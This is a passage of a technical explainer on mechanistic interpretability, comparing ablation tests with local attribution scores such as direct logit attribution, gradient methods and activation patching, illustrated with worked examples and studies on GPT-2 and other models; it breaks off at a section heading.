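# Ablation tests and local attribution scores: what each can identify about the parts of a model

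## What is measured when a component is removed or scored

An ablation test measures how much worse a neural network's output gets when researchers remove one of its parts. A local attribution score estimates how much that part contributes while the network runs undisturbed. Both tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. Both produce a number that people tend to read as "how much this part matters". The two numbers often disagree, but this need not indicate a mistake, because they measure different things.

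### A transformer as a running sum

Most of the experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token. Between input and output, every token position has a long vector of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as a shared running total and calls it the residual stream.

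Two kinds of parts add to the total. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to them), uses those weights to mix what the stream holds there, transforms the mixture, and adds the result at the current position. A feedforward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time, and each of its neurons adds a fixed vector scaled by how active the neuron is. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has about 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

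Since every part only adds, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the parts have written. A last matrix, the unembedding W_U, turns that vector into logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out as

logits = (token embedding + sum of head writes + sum of feedforward writes) · W_U

and one can multiply each term by W_U separately, which gives each part its own share of each logit. There is a wrinkle. Real models rescale the final vector just before W_U, by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the split is exact only if one freezes that factor at the value it had in the run.

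A transformer is a graph as well as a sum, with an edge from each part to every later part that takes in its output. Removing an early head therefore changes the input to later ones. A removal test includes all of these downstream effects, which a share-of-the-sum calculation leaves out.

From here on, a *component* is any part of the computation that we can single out and change: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a direction in activation space (an axis often proposed to represent a human-readable feature), or a written reasoning step.

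### The necessity score

To say that the output got worse, we need a number for how good it is. We call this number the *output utility*, U, where higher is better. It might be accuracy, negative loss, or the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

Next comes the intervention. The notation do(A = a), from the statistics of causation, means: run the model as usual, but force component A to the value a regardless of what its inputs would have made it, and let everything downstream recompute. An *ablation* is an intervention of this kind in which the value a is supposed to carry no relevant information. The rule that supplies a is the *removal mode*; zero is the simplest, and averages and values borrowed from other inputs are common. The *necessity score* is then

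N(A) = U(intact) − U(A ablated)

for a stated removal mode and a stated set of inputs. A positive score means that removal hurts, a negative one that the model does better without the component. Signs vary between papers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the effect of an ablation as the ablated logit minus the intact one, so under their formula a removal that hurts gets a negative number.

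Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, are unusually explicit about the purpose of such a score. They ask how well the model could have done on the task, at best, without the component. This standard is demanding because it excludes any damage caused by the stand-in value rather than by the loss of the component.

An intervention also has to act on the component it names, and this is easy to get wrong. In GPT-2, each head computes its own output, then a projection matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer before adding the result to the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing. This runs without error, but it removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a word-copying task, the effects measured with that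 code had almost no correlation with the effects of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

The textbook notion of necessity is all-or-nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. N(A), however, is a matter of degree. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) connects the two by reporting the share of the original margin that an ablation removes. At a share of 0.3 the model has lost some confidence, and above 1 its decision has flipped. A paper that calls a head "necessary" may mean either the all-or-nothing sense or the graded one.

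### The local attribution score

A *local attribution score* is computed from the intact model's state, or from a state very close to it. One version takes the dot product of a component's output to the residual stream and the answer token's column in the unembedding matrix W_U. Another takes the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with a small change in the component's output, and multiplies it by the full change being considered.

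Local attribution scores take little compute. *Characterize Then Distill* used a single backward pass to screen all 1,600 heads of a model, then ablated only a shortlist: the top 40 at each decision plus a running list of 16 that scored high overall. The scores agreed only moderately with the exact effects, so the study relied on the ablations. Li and Janson caution more generally that a gradient is local even when averaged over many inputs, and that in a strongly nonlinear model the slope at one point may reveal little about what happens far from it.

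### Direct and total effects

The difference between the two measurements also arises outside neural networks. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) retells a classic case in which a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The *total effect* of the pill is the whole change in the thrombosis rate when women take it, including the change due to prevented pregnancies. The *direct effect* is the change the pill would cause if pregnancy stayed as it would have been without the pill. A harmful direct effect and a total effect close to zero could both be correct results for the same pill.

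For a component A and an ablation do(A = a):

- total effect = U(A set to a, later components recompute) − U(intact)
- direct effect = U(A set to a, all other components keep their intact values) − U(intact)

The necessity score is the total effect with its sign reversed. McGrath and colleagues show that, if the final rescaling is frozen, the write-times-unembedding score corresponds to the direct effect, also with its sign reversed. The match is exact when the component's output is set to zero and approximate when it is replaced with something else.

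This kind of direct effect can be measured in a network because one can run the same prompt twice, record every internal value, and put any of them back. It is awkward to measure in patients, since one would have to observe the same person both treated and untreated.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has two components, *a* and *b*, and each letter also stands for the number its component writes. Component *a* writes 2.0. Component *b* reads *a* and writes 1.4 if *a* is below 1 and 0 otherwise. The model's output is *a* + *b*, which is also the utility. Removing a component means setting its number to zero.

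| Run | *a* | *b* | Output | Change from intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | |
| *a* set to 0, *b* recomputes | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 (total effect of removing *a*) |
| *a* set to 0, *b* keeps its intact value | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 (direct effect of removing *a*) |
| *a* untouched, *b* set to 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 | +1.4 (indirect effect, through *b* alone) |
| *b* set to 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

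So *a* contributes 2.0 and has a necessity score of 0.6. Multiplying the gradient by the value of *a* also gives the contribution of 2.0, because *b* is flat near *a* = 2.0 and the slope of the output there is 1. That slope does not reflect the jump below *a* = 1. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect (−2.0 + 1.4 = −0.6) because the output is a sum. They need not do so when later components combine their inputs nonlinearly.

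The contribution of *a*, 2.0, measures how much of the output came from *a* in this run. Its necessity score, 0.6, measures how much worse the output would be without *a*. The contribution is useful for explaining the run, while the necessity score is useful for judging whether deleting *a* would disable the behaviour. Here, the 0.6 suggests that it would not. For *b*, both scores are correctly 0, because *b* added nothing in this run and the model loses nothing without *b* as long as *a* is in place.

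The drop of 0.6 also depends on the value that replaces *a*. Replacing *a* with 1.2 instead of 0 leaves *b* inactive, so the output falls to 1.2. That is a drop of 0.8, which is larger even though *a* changes less.

The arithmetic in this case is contrived, but large models behave somewhat like it. McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model of the Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact. For most prompts and layers, the drop from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the drop to be at least as large, since removal deletes that contribution and may also disrupt later computation.

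### The indirect object identification task

Many of the relevant experiments use a single small task, indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it with prompts such as:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Even before any component is removed, the model's score depends on how it is measured. The model preferred the right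 name on 99.3% of the prompts but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, presumably with other prompts or a stricter rule than beating one rival name.

IOI is popular because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads, a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out the behaviour. Three "name mover" heads at the end of the circuit attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. These heads have large direct effects, but when the team removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying, much as *b* does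 for *a*.

### Necessary for what?

Even when U and the removal mode are fixed, "this component is necessary" can be a claim about one input, an average, or every model that does the task, and each claim requires different evidence.

A component is *necessary on this input* if, for one particular prompt, the output would have been worse without it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a counterfactual claim, the most demanding kind in its scheme, and argues that it requires a model of what stays fixed. For a raw component, this seems less difficult than it sounds, because researchers have all the network's weights and can run the prompt again with the component removed. They do have to specify whether later components may respond, which in the example above is the difference between 0.6 and 2.0. The requirement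 is harder to meet when the claim concerns a concept, such as honesty or refusal, because it is then unclear which vector to remove.

N(A) usually reports whether a component is *necessary on average*, which can hide an effect confined to a few inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated directions in GPT-2 small that become active for particular names in IOI prompts. Removing one lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its own name was the right answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Over the whole test set, removing the most selective direction lowered the mean logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.60. That overall change could make the direction look unimportant, although it does a specific job on a small share of the inputs. It does only part of that job, since the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time with the top five directions removed,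 and the study calls them contributory rather than necessary. Opposite effects can also cancel in an average, so a component that helps on half the prompts and harms equally on the other half scores zero.

Removing a component from a single model cannot establish that every model doing the task needs such a component. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that write directly to the answer, but not all of them attend to the two names as the name movers do. Even a single network may have more than one way to do the task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that different groups of neurons can each be enough to produce the same answer, more often when the model's confidence in that answer is low.

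### From a drop to a claim

When does a drop in utility, or the absence of one, justify a claim about what the component does?

If performance falls when a head is removed, "that head must have been contributing causally", according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Taken narrowly, this is right. Provided the intervention affected only that head, the drop shows *functional influence*, meaning that the output depends on the head under the removal used. It does not show what the head represents or how the rest of the model uses it. Huang ranks evidence about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (whether one can read the information off the component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. He found five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal hurt copying far more than the removal of random heads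 did. He classes this evidence as an intervention effect and does not claim that the heads compute the copying.

Influence and role can also differ for whole circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed the heads and MLP blocks in a task's own circuit, then those in another task's circuit. Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time, so the drop was poor evidence that a circuit was specific to the task it was named after. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of a circuit ablation as an effect of the chosen removal, "not yet a unique localisation". A stronger claim requires identification, meaning evidence that rules out rival explanations. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports.

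A removal that causes no drop is no easier to interpret. In the worked example, *b* contributes zero and removing it doesn't lower the output. But if a researcher deleted *b* for those reasons, the model's output would fall to zero as soon as *a* failed.

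## How local attribution scores are computed and why they differ from removal

In the worked example with *a* and *b*, the contribution of *a* was the number it wrote. Components of a real model write vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, and later components process most of those vectors further. A local attribution score therefore needs a rule for converting what a component writes into an effect on the output. Several rules are in use, and they differ mainly in how much of the model they hold fixed.

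### Projecting a write onto the output

*Direct logit attribution* is the name for the write-times-unembedding score. When the output utility is a logit difference, the formula is

DLA(A) = w_A · (u_right − u_wrong) / s

Here w_A is the vector that component A adds to the residual stream at the last position, u_right and u_wrong are the two answers' columns in W_U, and s is the final rescaling factor. Both s and all other components keep their values from the intact run. One forward pass gives a score for every component, and the sign shows which of the two answers the component pushes towards.

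Because s is frozen, a head's score can differ from the effect of deleting the head even when no later head or MLP changes its output. Suppose a head's write has a dot product of 6 with the answer direction, all other writes together have 8, and s is 4. The logit difference is 14/4 = 3.5, and the head's score is 6/4 = 1.5. If deleting the head also shortens the final vector so that s falls to 3.2, the logit difference becomes 8/3.2 = 2.5, a drop of 1.0 rather than 1.5.

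Like any score that measures a component's share of the sum, this one also omits the component's effects through later components. A mid-layer head that matters only as input to a later head therefore scores near zero.

### Following the slope

*Gradient times activation* includes those routes:

G(A) = a · ∂U/∂a, with the gradient taken at the intact state

When a is a vector, the product in G(A) is a dot product. The gradient follows every path from the component to the output, so it includes the responses of later components, but only at the rates that hold in the intact run, as if the rest of the model were linear. G(A) is in effect an estimate of the drop in output from setting A to zero, and it is exact when the output is linear in a.

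The same idea works for other replacement values. In *activation patching*, a researcher records A's value a′ on a second prompt, usually one with a different answer, and inserts it into the run on the first prompt. Doing this for every component takes one new forward pass per component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the results at once:

Î(A) = (a′ − a) · ∂U/∂a

This estimates the change in the output, so it has the opposite sign from the necessity score. With a′ = 0, it reduces to −G(A).

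Attribution patching takes far less computation than exact patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons when the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model processes a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per position. Exact patching would need a forward pass for each of these, while attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

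### When the slope is flat

Suppose the output is y = tanh(3a), where a is an activation. As a increases from 0, y rises steeply from 0 and then levels off near 1. At a = 1, the output is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.03, so gradient times activation is also about 0.03. Setting a to zero reduces the output by 0.995, to 0.

The slope predicts the effect of small changes reasonably well. Lowering a from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.004, and the slope predicts 0.003. Lowering a to 0.5 reduces the output by 0.090, but the slope predicts only 0.015, and the error grows as a falls further. So 0.03 correctly describes the effect of a small change in a, but it is a very poor estimate of the effect of removing it. Using the slope at a = 0 doesn't help, because that slope is 3 and overshoots just as badly.

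*Integrated gradients* averages the slope over the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, write it as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where x is the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. For tanh(3a) with a baseline of zero, this gives 0.995, the full cost of removal. That is no coincidence. When a single quantity moves and everything else follows the model's normal rules, integrating the slope along the way just gives the difference between the endpoints.

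With several inputs, all of them move together along a fixed straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Neuron conductance, a version for hidden neurons, tracks how each neuron's activation changes as the input moves along this line, and its scores over a whole layer add up to the same total.

### When two components need each other

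Saturation concerns how the output curves as one component changes. A different problem arises when the effect of one component depends on another. For example, if y = ab and a = b = 1, setting either component to zero lowers the output by 1, so the two drops sum to 2 although the output was only 1. Gradient times activation also gives 1 for each component, and it predicts the effect of each removal exactly because y is linear in each component when the other is fixed. The double counting is therefore not an approximation error. Integrated gradients gives each component 0.5, so its scores sum to the output.

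The opposite case is y = a + b − ab, which Liu and colleagues use as a toy model. At (1, 1), either component alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

| At a = b = 1 | y = ab (both needed) | y = a + b − ab (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing *a* alone | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation for *a* | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for *a*, from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |

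The numbers for *b* are the same by symmetry. Integrated gradients scores add up to the correct total in both columns, but they are the same whether both components are needed or either one is enough. Single-removal scores differ between these two cases, but they add up to the wrong total in each.

The 0.5 is also the average effect of removing *a* with and without *b*. In ab, removing *a* lowers the output by 1 when *b* is present and by 0 when *b* is absent. In the second function these effects are swapped, so the average is the same. A component's average effect over all such contexts is its *Shapley value*, a concept from the theory of how to divide the gains of cooperation. Liu and colleagues confirm that their path-level version of integrated gradients matches the Shapley values in the toy model. They do not claim this for networks in general, where each of k paths would need to be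 tested in 2^(k−1) contexts.

### Interaction effects in real models

Activation patching runs into the same dependence. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways of patching. One can run the model on the clean prompt and give a component its value from a corrupted prompt, which is a removal. Or one can run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the component's clean value. The two effects differ by an interaction term:

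effect of removal = effect of restoration + INT

INT = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, A restored) − Y(clean, A removed) + Y(corrupted)

With the corrupted state at (0, 0), removal has an effect of 1 on the product ab, restoration has an effect of 0, and INT = 1. For a + b − ab, removal has an effect of 0, restoration has an effect of 1, and INT = −1.

The paper proves a bound on the size of this term for a smooth output:

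|INT| ≤ (distance A moves) × (distance everything bypassing A moves) × (largest curvature in between)

If the rest of the model responds linearly between the clean and corrupted states, the interaction is zero no matter how far apart those states are. Otherwise, the interaction can grow as the two prompts move apart. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six GPT-2 small attention heads from their clean to their corrupted values on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

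The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components rank as important. The team ranked all heads by removal and by restoration, then correlated the two rankings. For a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names, it was 0.15. All of these results use exact patches, so none of the disagreement comes from gradient approximation.

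Restoring a head and removing it can have very different effects, so neither test gives a complete list of important heads. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, a name mover head, to the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. For heads that detect the repeated name, removal from the clean run did substantial damage, but restoration had almost no effect because a prompt with three different names has no repetition for later heads to act on.

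The effects of separate removals also don't add up to the effect of a joint removal. Patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit was patched, the remaining heads were pushing towards the wrong name, so patching them too raised the logit difference by 1.08.

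Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled by Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into network weights, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Influence in attribution graphs

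A more recent score comes from *attribution graphs*, which represent a model's computation on one prompt as a network of features. Building one requires training a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that approximates their outputs using a large set of features, few of which are active at a time. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the output logits, and error nodes for the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge is the direct, linear contribution of one node to another.

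Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, define the influence of a node n on one chosen logit as

I(n) = sum, over all paths from n to the logit, of the product of the normalised edge weights

Normalising turns each edge into a share of its target's input. Suppose 40% of a logit's input comes directly from feature n and 60% from feature m, and half of m's input comes from n. Then n's influence on the logit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

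The edges are linear only if the attention weights and rescaling factors stay at their values in this run, so the graph covers indirect routes but leaves out any change in where heads attend. Influence is also a share, so it would stay the same if every contribution to the logit doubled, and a reader can't tell from an influence of 0.7 how far the logit would fall without n. The transcoder adds another difference, because the features in the graph belong to the substitute and only approximately to the model.

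### The failures behind AtP\*

In 2024 Kramár and colleagues studied when attribution patching misses components that matter, and found two common causes. The first is a form of the tanh problem. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it could attend to, and the softmax function turns these comparisons into attention weights between 0 and 1. Once a weight is close to 1, small changes to the query barely change it, so the gradient is nearly zero. Yet replacing the query with one from another prompt may shift the head's attention to a different position.

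Their repair computes this one step exactly. It combines the query from the second prompt with the keys from the first, works out the attention weights that result, and only then goes back to a linear estimate:

Î(query) = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · ∂U/∂(attention weights)

The method handles keys similarly. The whole correction adds less compute than two forward passes. On one set of prompts in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter open model, it accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

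The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is off by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

The team introduced GradDrop to break up such cancellations. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes a separate estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. The evidence that cancellation was the problem is good but incomplete. The team examined three neurons whose ranks GradDrop had greatly improved. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must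 have been between two indirect routes.

AtP\*, the method with both repairs, is intended as a first filter, after which users patch the top-ranked components exactly. This reveals which of those scores were too high, but it misses components whose scores were too low to put them near the top. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which puts a statistical limit on how large an overlooked effect could be.

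### Scores checked against interventions in 2026

*Characterize Then Distill* contains an unusually direct test of several scores. The model, Qwen3-14B, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, and the first letter of each code counts as one decision. At ten such decisions in a single summary, the study ablated each of the model's 1,600 heads exactly, replacing its output with its average over the document. It then compared the drops with the scores:

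| Score | Correlation with exact effect, all heads | Share of the exact top 20's effect captured by the score's own top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order (gradient) estimate | 0.84 | 92% |
| First-order estimate, routes through later attention cut | 0.36 | 48% |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.63 | not given |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps, routes cut | 0.22 | 29% |
| Direct logit attribution | −0.11 to 0.07 | not given |

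The rows with cut routes come from a software error that blocked the gradient through later attention layers. The error is useful because it isolates how much of the heads' effect is indirect. When *Characterize Then Distill* repeated the screening without the error on 50 documents, two heads in layer 27 entered the top eight for decisions about the later characters of a code. The faulty version could not detect their effect, which runs through later layers.

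Integrated gradients performed worse than the plain gradient, although it handles saturation better in theory. The study's tentative explanation is that moving every layer towards its baseline at once takes the model through unnatural states. Five steps also give only a coarse approximation of the integral.

The figure of 0.84 comes from ten decisions in one document, and large effects dominate it. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.51, partly because of noise in the "exact" measurement. Identical forward passes on the study's hardware differed by a standard deviation of 0.046 in the utility, so a single head's effect below about 0.14 was indistinguishable from zero. Between 71 and 397 heads per decision exceeded that threshold, so the order of the remaining heads, more than a thousand per decision, means little.

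In a larger comparison of 1,959 decisions between a code and a similar one mentioned earlier, the median rank correlation with the exact effects was 0.69 for the first-order estimate and 0.40 for direct logit attribution. The comparison may favour the first-order estimate somewhat, because a first-order screen chose the heads to ablate. But the individual heads fit the expected pattern. A head in the final layer scored 0.33 under direct logit attribution, with an exact effect of 0.63. A head in layer 30 of 40, which rereads the earlier code, scored 0.05, with an exact effect of 0.27.

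Friedman and Song tested graph influence on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They edited single facts in the model's weights, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and ranked features by how much their role in the graph changed. They then intervened on the top-ranked features in the unedited model to see whether they could weaken the old answer or bring out the new one. They compared these features with equal numbers chosen by plain influence, by activation, or at random.

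Changing a single feature rarely moved the logit much, whichever ranking was used to choose it. Across eight edits, single features with high influence suppressed the old answer more than those chosen by the new method. Changing features in sets had much larger effects. Over 24 edits, changing the top 5% together raised the new answer by 9.98 logits with the new method and by 5.90 with the influence ranking. The two suppressed the old answer nearly equally, at −42.4 and −41.3 logits respectively.

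Those suppression figures come from interventions that ranged from setting features to zero to giving them strongly negative values, up to eight times their normal size. The results report the best setting for each set of features, so they should not be read as the effect of removing them. A feature can have a large effect when pushed far outside its usual range and still make little difference when absent. The experiment supports the claim that high-influence features, as a group, can have large effects when manipulated. It does not establish whether a single feature's influence predicts its necessity score.

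In a third comparison, the ablations had small effects throughout. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, the practice of hiding hostile instructions in text given to a language model. Their influence score for an attention head multiplies three quantities:

S = (projection of the head's output onto the class direction) × (head's share of its layer's attention output) × (layer's share of the total over layers)

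To validate the combined score, they ablated six heads at a time and measured F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, on 30,000 examples. The intact model's F1 was about 0.912. When heads were selected on correctly detected attacks, ablating the six with the highest combined scores lowered F1 by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for the six chosen by the projection alone and 0.007 for the six chosen by the contribution shares alone. When heads were selected on correctly recognised harmless prompts, the projection alone produced the largest drop, 0.015, compared with 0.009 for both the combined score and the shares.

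The drops show that the classifier depends to some degree on these sets of heads. Bouger and colleagues also take them as confirmation that the score finds components with a causal role, and suggest that redundancy keeps the drops small. But the drops are weak evidence for the score, because removing heads chosen by a simpler criterion did more damage in one of the two groups, and the results include no random sets of six heads. If removing six random heads also caused a drop of 0.01, the ranking would be no better than a random choice.

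### Whether an ablation can validate a local score

An attribution patching score estimates the effect that exact patching would have, so exact patching is the right standard for checking it, provided both use the same replacement value and output measure. A large discrepancy between the two means that the estimate is wrong.

Direct logit attribution makes no such prediction, so a removal effect smaller than the direct contribution, like the earlier 0.6 against 2.0, does not refute it. The matching test is an intervention that affects the output only through the direct route, which *path patching* can provide. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that ordinary patching affects everything downstream, while path patching lets the change reach a single target. In its example, component A affects the output C, with B in between. B may be passing on A's signal, or A may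 reach C directly while B amplifies or dampens the result. Path patching can distinguish these two cases, unlike ordinary component patching.

Even in the matching test, agreement would only confirm that the code is correct, because if the rescaling is frozen, the direct effect of zeroing a head's write equals the head's direct logit attribution with its sign reversed. No ablation can determine whether the direct contribution is the interesting quantity.

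Scores that divide a total among components are even harder to check. In the ab example, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each component, but removing either one lowers the output by 1. This doesn't refute the 0.5, because the score doesn't measure the effect of removing one component while the other stays. A fair test would average each component's effect over contexts, as the Shapley value does, but this soon takes too much computation as the number of components grows.

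Liu and colleagues go further and argue that interventions of any kind do not explain what a unit does in the unaltered network, because they compare that network with a modified one. This is a fair point in favour of direct logit attribution and gradients, which use only the intact run. It applies less well to integrated gradients, the method Liu and colleagues start from, which evaluates the network at a series of inputs between a baseline and the real input. The model was given none of these inputs in the original run, and a different baseline can produce different scores.

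Still, researchers sometimes want a description of the undisturbed run. Bouger and colleagues used one to track how evidence for "attack" and "harmless" built up across the layers, and found that a single head in the last layer pushed towards "attack" on some prompts and "harmless" on others. A drop in F1 after ablation averages over such reversals. Kramár and colleagues only want to know which components matter, so they discard the sign by taking absolute values before averaging, which prevents opposite effects on different prompts from cancelling.

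Liu and colleagues' experiments show that a local method can help explain why a neuron contributes little to an output. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they picked a neuron that is highly active on images of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3". They split its contribution over the 16,384 paths from it to the output and found strong positive and negative paths that nearly cancelled. Ablating the neuron would probably change the score for "3" very little, but that result would not show whether strong paths cancelled or the neuron's connections to the output were weak.

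## What replaces a removed component

An ablation has to replace a component's output with some value, because the later layers of the network compute with it, and the size of the drop depends on the value chosen. In the example with *a* and *b*, replacing *a* with 1.2 instead of 0 changed the drop from 0.6 to 0.8. In trained models the difference can be so much larger that the same few activations look indispensable under one removal mode and irrelevant under another.

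### Six rules for the stand-in value

Write A(x) for the value that component A takes on input x, and M(x; A = a) for the model's output on x when one forces A to the value a and everything later recomputes. The common removal modes differ only in a:

- zero: a = 0
- mean: a = E[A(X′)], the average of A over a reference set of inputs
- resample: a = A(X′), where X′ is a random input unrelated to x
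- counterfactual input: a = A(π(x)), where π turns x into a matched prompt that lacks the information of interest
- added noise: a = A(x) + ε, where ε is random, usually Gaussian
- optimal constant: a = a\*, the single value that does the least damage on average over the task's inputs

Components in a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that setting a component's output to zero is therefore the same as deleting the component, while setting it to its mean is the same as replacing the component with a fixed bias vector. The later layers were trained with the component's usual output, and as Li and Subramani note, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for them, even though deletion sounds like the natural meaning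 of "removal".

Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, because a component may do different things at different places in a sentence. But their prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) vary in length, and only the longest reach the last positions. A mean over very few prompts nearly identifies them, so using it would restore the information that the ablation is supposed to remove. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all the late positions into one mean.

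The names of the modes are not standard. Li and Janson use "resample" for a value from an unrelated input, Li and Subramani use it for a value from the paired counterfactual prompt, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses it interchangeably with activation patching. That paper also divides a circuit ablation into six choices, so the name of a mode never specifies the whole procedure. "Gaussian" is ambiguous too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), it means replacing a head's output with a random draw that has the same mean and variance, which removes the original value entirely. It can also mean adding noise to the original value, which keeps that value as part of the result.

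### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and *partial* if it can depend on the input. Zero, mean, resampling and optimal constant ablation are total, while adding noise and using counterfactual inputs are partial.

A partial ablation can leave useful information behind. On IOI, the counterfactual prompt has new, unrelated names but the same template, place and object. A head that only marks where the verb is would take almost the same value on both prompts, so swapping one value for the other would have almost no effect. The swap is suited to finding which heads carry the names, but the small effect doesn't show that the model could do without this head.

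This method also requires a suitable counterfactual input. For the Greater-Than task, where the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", researchers change the first year to end in 01, which makes every later year a valid completion. In both tasks, the relevant information is in a few known words (the names or the first year), so researchers can replace those and keep the other tokens the same. Li and Janson argue that nobody can construct such pairs of inputs for many more general behaviours, and that constructing them for each new task takes human ingenuity.

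Noise leaves an unknown amount of information in place. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 XL with causal tracing, a technique for locating stored facts. It corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores single components and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding Gaussian noise to the subject's tokens lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing them with a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%. The difference is consistent with the noise leaving some information about the subject intact.

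The two kinds of corruption also produced different maps of where the model retrieves the fact. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability after noise and at most 42.6% after the constant. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% after noise and 1.7% after the constant. Li and Janson consider the constant's sharper map the better one. Some of its higher peak may come from the fitting, because they choose the constant to minimise the damage that remains after the component is restored. There is no independent record of where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts to check either map against.

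### Deletion and spoofing

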